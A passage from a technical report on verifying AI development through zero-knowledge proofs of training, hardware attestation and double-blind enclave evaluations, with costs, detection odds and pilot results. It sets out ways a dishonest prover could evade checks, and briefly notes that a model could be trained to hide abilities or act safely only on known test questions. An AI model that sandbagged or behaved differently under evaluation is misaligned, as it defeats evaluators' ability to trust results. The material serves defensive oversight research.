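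With H for a hash function, R for a Merkle root and ∘ for joining strings, the commitment in the first part is

H(H(specification) ∘ R(data) ∘ R(starting weights)).

The third part, monitoring network traffic, is needed because the prover produces all the other evidence. Without independent monitoring, the prover could train one model and write a consistent set of records for another. In the stronger version, the verifier installs its own physical tap on the network cables. In the weaker version, a network card signs a report of the traffic, which is easier to install but requires trust in the card's maker and its firmware. Neither version captures traffic inside a server, where groups of GPUs exchange data directly.

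### The first proof and the later ones

The first challenge, called the genesis proof, takes place before the main run starts. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the prover runs one complete training step on them from the starting weights. The prover then proves that the examples belong to the dataset, that the step followed the secret specification, and that the resulting weights are the first entry in the record. It can't have prepared the result in advance, because it couldn't know which examples the verifier would pick. The proof shows that the specification describes a computation the prover's machines can perform.

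Later challenges test single values. Suppose the model's first layer runs on server 1, which sends its output to server 2, and the verifier asks about one number in that output.

1. The prover opens the relevant row of inputs, say (2, 3), and column of weights, say (1, 0.5), against the Merkle roots it published.
2. The proof repeats the multiplication, 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, and compares the result with the committed one.
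3. The layer's activation function replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves 3.5 unchanged. The proof confirms this with a table of all possible inputs, which is short because training stores these values in 16 bits.
4. The proof checks that 3.5 also appears at the right place in the message that the tap recorded.

If the prover had secretly used a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, server 1 would have sent 3.8, which is inconsistent with the committed weights. The verifier sees none of these numbers. It gets a proof of about 200 KB that every check passed, and can verify the proof on a laptop in milliseconds.

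The blueprint differs from earlier systems in its second step. Freivalds' check and the sumcheck save work by rearranging sums, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. The blueprint's proof therefore repeats each sampled sum one addition at a time, in the GPU's order and with its rounding. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the equations the prover must show hold, and the number of constraints largely determines how much computation the proof requires. The prover never has to convert the model to integers, but each operation it proves takes a lot of computation.

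The choice of hash function also affects how much computation a proof takes. The network tap uses SHA-256, which ordinary chips compute quickly but which takes about 7,500 constraints per use inside a proof. The prover's own commitments use Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, which takes about 75.

### What 4,605 samples can catch

The blueprint's standard challenge checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a matrix. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹, which agrees with the paper's figure of 10⁻²⁰. The protection weakens quickly as the share of false entries falls.

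| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all | Samples needed for a chance of 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | About 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 63% | About 460,000 |

The verifier can also catch a false step only if it samples that step. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000, it will miss them all only about four times in 100,000. But if a run of 100,000 steps contains a single false one, the same sample will miss it 99% of the time. After that step, the prover can train honestly from the altered weights, so checks of all later steps will pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this limit and describe the scheme as good enough to detect bulk cheating, without the certainty of a full cryptographic proof.

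The verifier commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after the prover's record is final, so the prover can't predict which steps, layers and entries will be checked. The prover must therefore be able to produce values from any step after the seed is revealed, which can take a lot of storage. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. Adam's running averages would add several times as much. To reduce storage, the verifier can divide the run into short windows, each with its own seed, or the prover can keep occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps in between. If the prover can't produce a sampled value, the verifier must count that as a failure. Otherwise a dishonest prover could claim to have lost any data that would expose it.

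### Where the savings come from

In the example model, a typical matrix product in one layer has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 34 million, and each entry takes 16,384 multiply-add steps. At 90 constraints per step, proving the whole product takes about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Proving a sample of 4,605 entries takes about 7 × 10⁹, roughly 7,000 times fewer.

The paper estimates that a full step would need 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints if every layer used this kind of sampling. Proving the step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. The paper's figures for the savings are inconsistent. The text gives a factor of 82,000, the totals imply about 210,000, and multiplying out the listed layer sizes gives only about 8,500.

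Even the sampled version would cost $14,000 per step, so using it on all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. The verifier therefore samples steps too. The paper suggests 10,000 challenges on single operations at about $12 each, 500 on the forward or backward pass of one layer, 100 on chains of six layers, and 10 on full steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget.

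The table separates the proofs from the costs that the prover bears during training whether or not anyone challenges it.

| Cost to the prover | Share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; the tested version added 1.6–3.3% |
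| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| **Total during training** | **About 2–10%** | |
| Proofs for a compute limit only | About 0.02% | Estimate |
| Proofs for the suggested mix | 0.33% | Estimate |
| Proofs of 1,000 full steps | About 14% | Estimate |

The last two rows matter for judging the headline claim because its strong odds of catching false steps and its low price come from different sampling plans. The strong odds are for a verifier who samples 1,000 steps, and proving that many in full would cost about $14 million. The low price is for a mix with only 10 steps proved in full. Those 10 steps alone would catch a prover who falsified 1% of the steps only about 10% of the time. The mix's 10,600 smaller challenges improve those odds by an amount that depends on how much of each step is false.

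The paper describes its overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the older estimate, but this compares a spot check with a proof of every operation. Most of the gain comes from proving less, since a floating-point operation takes far longer to prove than an integer one. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that a complete floating-point proof for one token in one block of a 14-billion-parameter model would take 33.87 hours, or about 67 days for all 48 blocks. An integer version would take 95 seconds per block. The blueprint's own assumptions imply a similarly slow proof, at about seven hours per block on one GPU.

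The estimate for a full step may also be too low, because it covers only 2,048 tokens. A run of this size uses about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token means about 15.6 trillion tokens. Over 100,000 steps, that is 156 million tokens per step. A real step would therefore add up the gradients from about 76,000 batches of 2,048 tokens. The paper doesn't estimate what it would take to sample among these batches or to prove the sum.

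### The price of repeatable training

The largest overhead during training comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured it by training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a step took 540 milliseconds instead of 532, an increase of 1.6%. With 8,192 tokens, the increase was 8.2%. The increase came almost entirely from the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and would probably grow further with longer sequences.

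This overhead is much lower than the 67% or more that Arun and colleagues measured for Verde, but Verde needs different types of GPU to produce the same results. In the blueprint, the prover repeats steps on the same type of GPU it used for training, so it only has to fix the order of operations on that type. However, the proof software has to imitate each GPU type's rounding exactly, and engineers currently have to write that part by hand for every new chip.

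The measurement also leaves out tensor parallelism, a common technique for large models in which the GPUs in a server each compute part of a matrix product and then add up their results. The available settings that make this addition repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The paper estimates that the faster one could make each training step take 6% to 10% longer. The GPUs may be able to avoid much of the delay by computing while they wait, but nobody has tested this on a full training run. The researchers propose writing new software for this one operation.

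### Proving a compute total

The first policy use the researchers have in mind is a limit on training compute, which some laws already use as a threshold. Before training, the prover commits to a maximum. Every step proof then includes a running total:

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *F*(step), with *F*(*t*) ≤ *F*(max).

In the example run, each of the 100,000 steps takes about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. If the prover had committed to a maximum of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, it could prove the whole run and about 5,000 extra steps. Step 105,264 would take the total past the limit, and the prover could no longer produce a valid proof.

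The counter adds up only the work in the declared specification, so the verifier also has to catch a prover who does more work than it declares. The paper covers four ways to do this.

- If the model is wider than declared, its weight matrices have a different shape, and opening a single committed weight can expose the mismatch.
- If the model has extra layers, the committed chain of layers ends too early and the gradients at the last declared layer don't match. There is also more traffic than there should be.
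- If the prover trains on α times as much data as it declared, only one input in α belongs to the committed dataset. A verifier who opens *Q* random inputs catches this with probability 1 − α^(−*Q*). For twice the data, seven openings give a 99% chance, and for 10% extra data, 49 openings do.
- If the prover runs extra steps, the network tap counts more rounds of communication than the record contains.

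The researchers estimate that such checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in total, because each lie about compute leaves a trace that is easy to find.

This argument has two gaps, both involving computation done elsewhere. The first is that the genesis proof shows what the starting weights were, but not where they came from. A prover could start with a model it had already trained for months in secret, and the counter would still begin at zero. The paper leaves this problem to a later extension. The seed that Choi and colleagues calculate from the training data would help, because it determines the random starting weights.

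A prover could also use one false step in the middle of the run to swap in weights from a secret run, then continue honestly. The tap wouldn't reveal the swap, because later traffic would match the later commitments, and sampling would probably miss the one false step. Proof-of-learning checks for such jumps in the weights. A proof that the weights moved only a little at every step might prevent this, but the blueprint doesn't include one. Both tricks need a second source of computing, so a proven total for a declared run is only as reliable as the verifier's answer to question 5, on undeclared computing.

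To show compliance with a rule about training data, the prover can prove that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the committed dataset. The prover runs the classifier on random examples and proves the results without revealing the examples. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 examples, the verifier can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 0.1% of the dataset. A dataset of ten billion documents could still contain up to ten million forbidden ones.

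### What the blueprint still needs

The researchers list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They argue that specialized verification chips would take six to ten years. They measured parts of the overhead during training, but the figures for proving are estimates. Each operation could require from 50 to 150 constraints, and the assumed speed of a million constraints per second on each GPU may be optimistic.

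They consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest part, because if it failed, the protocol would need to be redesigned. Their claim that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with a million parameters or more is too broad, since Kaizen did so with 10.1 million parameters in 2024. Their narrower claim, that nobody has done it for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, is consistent with all the systems described here.

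The scheme would not cover many current frontier models. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, in which the choice of active weights depends on the data, training spread over several data centers, or reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the prover would also have to prove that the committed model wrote the answers it trained on and, for some methods, how the second model that scores those answers was trained. The suggested starting point is mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is right.

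The network tap needs work too. The software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public format, so a verifier can't yet match the recorded bytes to the numbers in the prover's commitments. The protocol also assumes that nobody has compromised the tap or set it up to help the prover.

Silent hardware errors are another problem. At the rates the paper cites, one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, a run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them. A verifier using an exact check can't distinguish such an error from tampering. If the verifier accepts occasional errors, a dishonest prover can disguise its changes as hardware faults, much as it could hide them within the tolerance in proof-of-learning.

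### Progress since June 2026

The blueprint's first goal, a proven limit on pretraining compute, is still being researched. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a grant for one of its three researchers to design and attack such protocols, while a separate team builds prototypes. According to the grant proposal, the most likely failure is finding no protocol that is both secure and affordable. Another group, at the University of Birmingham, is working on proofs of training compute, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

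The closest thing to a new system is zkLLMPoT, from October 2026. Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training, but it doesn't prove how the model was trained. The prover commits to a finished model, the verifier then picks some test texts, and the prover shows how well the model predicts them. The proof therefore takes the same amount of work however long the training took. They estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of the main operations. This could help with question 3, on test results, but it doesn't show what data or compute went into the model.

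The survey part of *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, from November 2026, lists proofs of fine-tuning but none of pretraining a language model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes zero-knowledge proofs its tentative plan B, to be used if they mature. Its plan A has the same basic structure as the blueprint, with network taps and random samples from records that the prover committed to in advance, but the verifier would have the samples checked on computers cut off from all networks instead of asking for proofs.

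## How secure hardware vouches for what it runs

In attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and on a well-tuned system the chip's protections slow the provider by only a few percent. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

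The process has five steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware on its GPUs can read the private key.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the hardware stores the results. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
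3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and this number, so the prover can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values that the approved software should give.
5. If everything matches, a key server releases the keys that decrypt the model or the data. Otherwise the machine has only encrypted files.

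The measurements form a chain. With H for a hash function and ∘ for joining strings, a machine that starts its firmware, then its operating system, then one program records:

*m*₁ = H(0 ∘ H(firmware))
*m*₂ = H(*m*₁ ∘ H(operating system))
*m*₃ = H(*m*₂ ∘ H(program))

An altered operating system changes *m*₂ and therefore *m*₃. The altered system can't correct the record afterwards, because the hardware lets software extend the chain but not overwrite it. It would have to break the hash function to produce the expected *m*₃.

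### One model, from encrypted file to answer

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to run a secret model on a cloud company's computers. The developer wants to hide the weights from the cloud company, and the customer wants to hide the prompt from both. Computing directly on encrypted data is still too slow for large models, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere. The paper's design decrypts them only inside an enclave.

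1. The developer encrypts the weights, puts the file in ordinary cloud storage, and gives the decryption key to a key server.
2. The cloud company starts an enclave containing a program that can load and run models. The program holds no secrets, so all parties can inspect it.
3. Software outside the enclave copies the encrypted file into it.
4. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and sends the key server a signed report that includes the public one.
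5. The key server checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key, and sends it back. Only the enclave can read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
7. The customer's software checks the report too, then encrypts the prompt with the same public key.
8. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and returns an encrypted answer.

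The cloud company handles every file and message but can't read the weights, the prompt or the answer.

This design is meant for secrecy, so an overseer needs more from it. The program can load any model, so its hash doesn't show which weights it loaded. The enclave would also have to hash the decrypted weights and sign the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for training, in which the hardware attests to a temporary key that then signs all the code and data loaded later. The enclave should also sign each answer, since attestation normally happens only once, at the start.

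A matching hash also doesn't show what the program does. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. The simplest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file and so the same hash. Even a program written in good faith can have bugs, and an old version with a known flaw still produces genuine reports. The key server therefore has to stop accepting versions that are no longer safe.

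If the key server runs in the developer's cloud account, an attacker who takes over that account can change the access rule and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. Running the key server inside an enclave avoids this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup is harder to build.

### What the signature depends on

Forging a chip's signature without its key would require solving a problem that is infeasible as far as anyone knows. But anyone who obtains the key can produce a valid signature on a report for software the chip never ran. An enclave's security therefore rests only partly on computational hardness. It also depends on the key staying secret, which requires sound physical construction of the chip and trust that the manufacturer handled the key properly.

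Unlike with a zero-knowledge proof, nobody can calculate the chance that a false claim will pass a secure hardware check, because it depends on how much money, skill and access an attacker has. Checking more reports doesn't help, because a prover with a stolen key could run any model on an ordinary computer and pass every time, unless the verifier noticed that one chip's key had signed reports for more work than one chip can do.

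### What the protection costs

A GPU in confidential mode calculates at nearly full speed, and the delay comes from moving data and commands in and out. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the GPU can't read the CPU's encrypted memory directly. The CPU has to re-encrypt everything and copy it to a shared staging area, where the GPU collects and decrypts it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, which the previous generation, Hopper, left unencrypted.

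Even small commands are slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 12 extra microseconds for each command sent to a B200, a Blackwell GPU. A standard serving program running a nine-billion-parameter model sent about 185 commands for every round of tokens, which added about 2.2 milliseconds per round. Each round took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and output fell from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179.

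Most of this loss is avoidable. The software can record a long series of commands once and have the GPU replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the extra time per round from 141% to 4%. The software can also copy finished tokens back in the background, so the GPU doesn't have to wait. These changes explain much of the disagreement between published figures.

Two studies from outside the companies that sell this technology measured how much it slows Hopper's H100 chip. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found throughput 4% to 8% lower, with smaller losses for larger batches. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, recorded 15% and 17% fewer tokens per second for two models on a rented cloud machine. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.) They advise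 reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

The table shows the loss of speed compared with the same machine without protection. The provider bears this cost.

| Work | Hardware | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving, untuned software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned | Eight B200s | About 3%, or 14% for short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
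| Serving a 397-billion-parameter model, tuned | B300s | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Serving models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | One H100 | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training models of about 40 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 10–12%, or about 20% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning models of 31 and 70 billion parameters | Eight H200s or B300s | 18–32% | Verma and Drean |

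Companies that sell confidential computing have a reason to report small slowdowns, but they published some of the highest figures as well as the lowest. Asad and Grunseid, who reported the lowest, work at Confidential.ai. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, found that the wait between tokens could more than double with untuned software and few simultaneous users. A provider that tunes its software can therefore realistically expect to lose a few percent of its speed, and one that doesn't should expect to lose a third or more.

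Training loses more speed than well-tuned inference because the GPUs exchange results at every step. The two sets of training figures used different software and kinds of training, which probably accounts for part of the gap. In Verma and Drean's tests, low-rank adaptation lost about 30% of its speed, while full fine-tuning lost about 20%. Low-rank adaptation trains only an add-on to the model, which takes less computation per step but nearly as much coordination, so the fixed delays make up a larger share of the time.

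### Models too large for one server

All these measurements come from single servers. NVIDIA supports confidential mode on up to eight linked Blackwell GPUs. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight have about 1.46 TB. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion parameters needs 2 TB for its weights alone, which is too much to fit, and it needs more memory for users' conversations. Training takes far more, commonly about 16 bytes per weight with the Adam optimizer. At that rate, eight B200s could train a model with at most about 90 billion parameters.

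Spreading the model over several servers is possible but slow. GPUs in different servers normally send data straight to the network card, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead pass through the CPUs at both ends, over a path that carries only about 10 GB a second per GPU. They didn't measure how much this would slow down a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* concluded in May 2026 that current systems were typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or for serving the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

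This limit may not last. A new standard called TDISP would let an enclave include the GPU and the network card, which would remove the detour. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls the version in its newest chips, Rubin, the third generation of the technology. NVIDIA designed these chips to extend the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. A rack that size would have enough memory for a multi-terabyte model, but a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs.

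### Who has to be trusted

The manufacturer has the most power to deceive the verifier. NVIDIA puts the key in the chip, publishes the expected measurements for its own firmware, and runs a service that checks the reports. Petrie and Aarne note that a verifier can check the reports offline, but it still relies on NVIDIA's list of genuine keys. A manufacturer that kept copies of the private keys could sign anything as if it were one of its chips. It could also certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, perhaps because a government ordered it to. The verifier has to trust the CPU's maker, usually Intel or AMD, in the same way.

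The enclave's software and hardware can also have flaws. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have found many vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's 2015 enclave technology. Petrie and Aarne add that researchers sometimes discover serious flaws that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine. Designers of fast processors have to balance security against speed and cost, so such flaws will probably keep appearing.

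Physical attacks are a bigger problem for oversight. Vendors designed enclaves mainly for customers who rent computers from a reputable cloud company, and as of 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering. But an AI developer that wants to deceive a regulator may own the building, employ the technicians and have months to work on a server. Researchers with physical access have defeated protections of this kind.

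### Making tampering harder

One remedy is a sealed enclosure around the chip or server. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which is enough for checking claims about past work. A wire mesh in the walls can reveal a break-in, because cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties. In one version, the chip calculates its signing key from those properties, so breaking in destroys the key. If the developer has also made promises about future work, such as staying below a compute limit, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can get around the rules.

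Inspectors can check a random sample of enclosures. The odds are the same as in recomputation, so 300 inspections would probably expose a developer who had tampered with 1% of them. But this assumes that tampering always leaves a visible trace. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and knew of no public break of any. They still think national intelligence agencies could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are also harder to seal than small security modules. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out.

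Open hardware reduces the need to trust a manufacturer. NVIDIA is unlikely to publish the full design of a GPU, but a separate verification chip could be small, simple and fairly slow, with few trade secrets to protect. Auditors could read its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three such chips from different manufacturers and accepting any result that at least two agree on, so that one dishonest manufacturer can't falsify a report.

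Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, addresses bugs. In *flexHEG*, Davidad cites HACMS, a US military research project that he says showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. He limits this claim to software, and a proof about a program doesn't stop someone from drilling into the chip that runs it.

### Chips designed for verification

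Petrie and Aarne combine these ideas in a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small processor with an open design sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the processor, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own records. The processor can also repeat some of the chip's work. A Blackwell GPU has about 192 parallel units, so fully rechecking the work of one unit would take roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power.

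Baker and colleagues also prefer separate verification hardware. They expect checks built into today's AI chips to have flaws that nobody can repair without a major effort by governments or companies, which could include replacing millions of chips.

Estimates differ on how long such hardware would take. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who argue for zero-knowledge proofs, estimate six to ten years for specialized verification chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for building the processor into new AI chips. That includes one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become too weak for frontier work. If manufacturers started now, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to five years for new chips, including the time to replace old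 ones, and one to three years for adding a processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also describes verification of data centers as possible within a few years, given serious efforts.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to replace the AI chips or add something to them. Additions are quicker, and Petrie and Aarne prefer replacing a server's network card, which third parties could do without much help from NVIDIA. But an attacker can more easily disconnect an added part, and a network card doesn't see work that stays within a server. All of these figures are rough estimates of the time needed once somebody commits to the work.

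### A domestic regulator and a rival state

Petrie and Aarne think limited physical security may be sufficient within one country, so today's enclaves may already be good enough for a domestic regulator. A company that wanted to extract keys from its servers would need specialists, equipment and the silence of everyone involved, and it would risk prosecution if anyone talked. The regulator can usually also compel the chip's manufacturer, or a cloud company that owns the servers, to cooperate.

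A rival state can protect its specialists from prosecution and spend far more on breaking a chip. China also has little reason to believe a report signed with a key that an American company created, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that both sides monitor how the verification chips are made and publish their own lists of genuine keys, which third parties could compare. Until such chips exist, they see enclaves as a stopgap, to be backed up with tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts to cheat.

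### What is in use, and for which questions

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer enclaves, which are in production use for protecting data. VentureBeat reports an industry survey in which 18% of organizations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it, though not necessarily for AI. Developers also have their own reason to adopt it, which is to protect model weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report strongly recommends it for this purpose when models have dangerous capabilities.

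Using enclaves to prove something about a model to an outsider is less mature. Attestation is best suited to question 4, whether the deployed model is the tested one. An evaluator could record the hash of the weights during a test, then require enclaves to report the same hash in deployment. This works today for models that fit on one server. For question 3, whether the model was tested as reported, evaluators have piloted running the test inside an enclave.

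Attested records of training could help answer question 1, whether the declared run produced these weights, and question 2, whether it obeyed the rules on compute and data. AICert, Mithril Security's tool for making such records, was still in development in August 2025, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned against using it in production. Purpose-built verification processors are mostly designs, though an early prototype measures power use. Attestation on today's chips can't answer question 5, whether there is undeclared computing, because a developer can run other work outside the enclave.

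## Testing a model without seeing it

In an outside safety test, the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret and the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret. Sending the questions through the developer's public service reveals them to the developer in plain text, while handing over the weights puts the developer's most valuable property at risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given outsiders a readable copy of frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret. The evaluator therefore usually sends the questions and relies on the developer's promise not to log them.

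Even an honest developer can let test questions slip into its training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that, by their reading, found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models, and a 2026 study in which leaked questions inflated the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer could train a model to hide its abilities on known questions, or to behave safely only on those questions.

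An enclave can keep both the model and the test questions secret. In *TRUCE* (2024), an early design for private benchmarking, the developer encrypts its model and the evaluator encrypts its questions, and only the enclave can decrypt either. The design is meant to answer question 3, on test results.

### Approving code that neither side can fully read

Cloud companies offer enclaves to protect customers from the cloud company. In a safety test, two customers share the machine and distrust each other. Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires can agree on a short program that reads both balances, outputs the richer person's name and deletes everything else. Each checks the enclave's signed report to confirm that it is running that program before sending in their balance.

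A safety test is harder to arrange because both sides bring code as well as data, and the code may contain trade secrets. The protocol has seven steps.

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that asks them.
2. One party rents an enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
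3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report of its software and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practice on.
5. Each party uploads its real data over an encrypted connection, along with its code. It can black out the secret parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
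7. The enclave runs the test once both have approved, and sends the result to whichever parties they agreed on.

The blacked-out code can use only functions from an approved list. It may multiply matrices, for example, but not open a network connection. A program called syft-restrict checks this, so the evaluator can approve the code without reading it and still know that it has no direct way to send the questions out.

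Even with the approved list, hidden code can affect the result that leaves the enclave. The developer's code could copy the evaluator's questions into the model's answers. This would be harmless if only the evaluator received the answers, but it would expose the questions if the developer received them too. A single whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, too little to reveal even one question. The parties therefore have to agree on how much information leaves the enclave and who receives it.

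### A rehearsal with public stand-ins

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, in 2024, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) rehearsed the process without secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of one of its own models, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of a confidential test. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

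Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for the evaluation.

The pilot showed that a company and a government body could jointly control a computation. It showed nothing about safety, since it put only five questions to an old model. Participants found the technical detail heavy and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The researchers left two security problems for later. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide, and in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might also reveal proprietary details.

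### The first test with real secrets

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, in this way. One was AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The other group, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

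For AVERI's test, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator saw the weights and Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses themselves. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method works on a commercial model, but not how safe that model is.

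The setup fell short of the full protocol in three ways, all of which required AVERI to trust Google more.

- Google's engineers judged it too much work to rebuild the model's code entirely from open-source components. AVERI could not inspect all of the remaining proprietary code, and the approved list didn't cover all of it either. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
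- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

The last problem is the most serious for oversight. An enclave protects its users from the cloud company as long as that company doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. But here the cloud company, Google, was also the developer under test. If Google's services had confirmed a false report, AVERI could have sent its prompts to a machine that Google could read. Nothing suggests that this happened. The setup still gives good protection against accidental leaks, the main concern of *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). A regulator that distrusts the developer should use another company's cloud and have someone else check the reports.

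Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they take this figure from NVIDIA and didn't measure it in the trial. As in 2024, they found that the main burden was human work, in this case legal agreements and code review, but they don't say how long either took. On the maturity scale, the trial counts as a pilot with real parties, though only for a model that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Their next step is to extend the method to clusters of many machines.

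The US government is also exploring the approach. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US standards institute that evaluates AI systems. They plan to use OpenMined's software for evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. The announcement does not name a developer or model.

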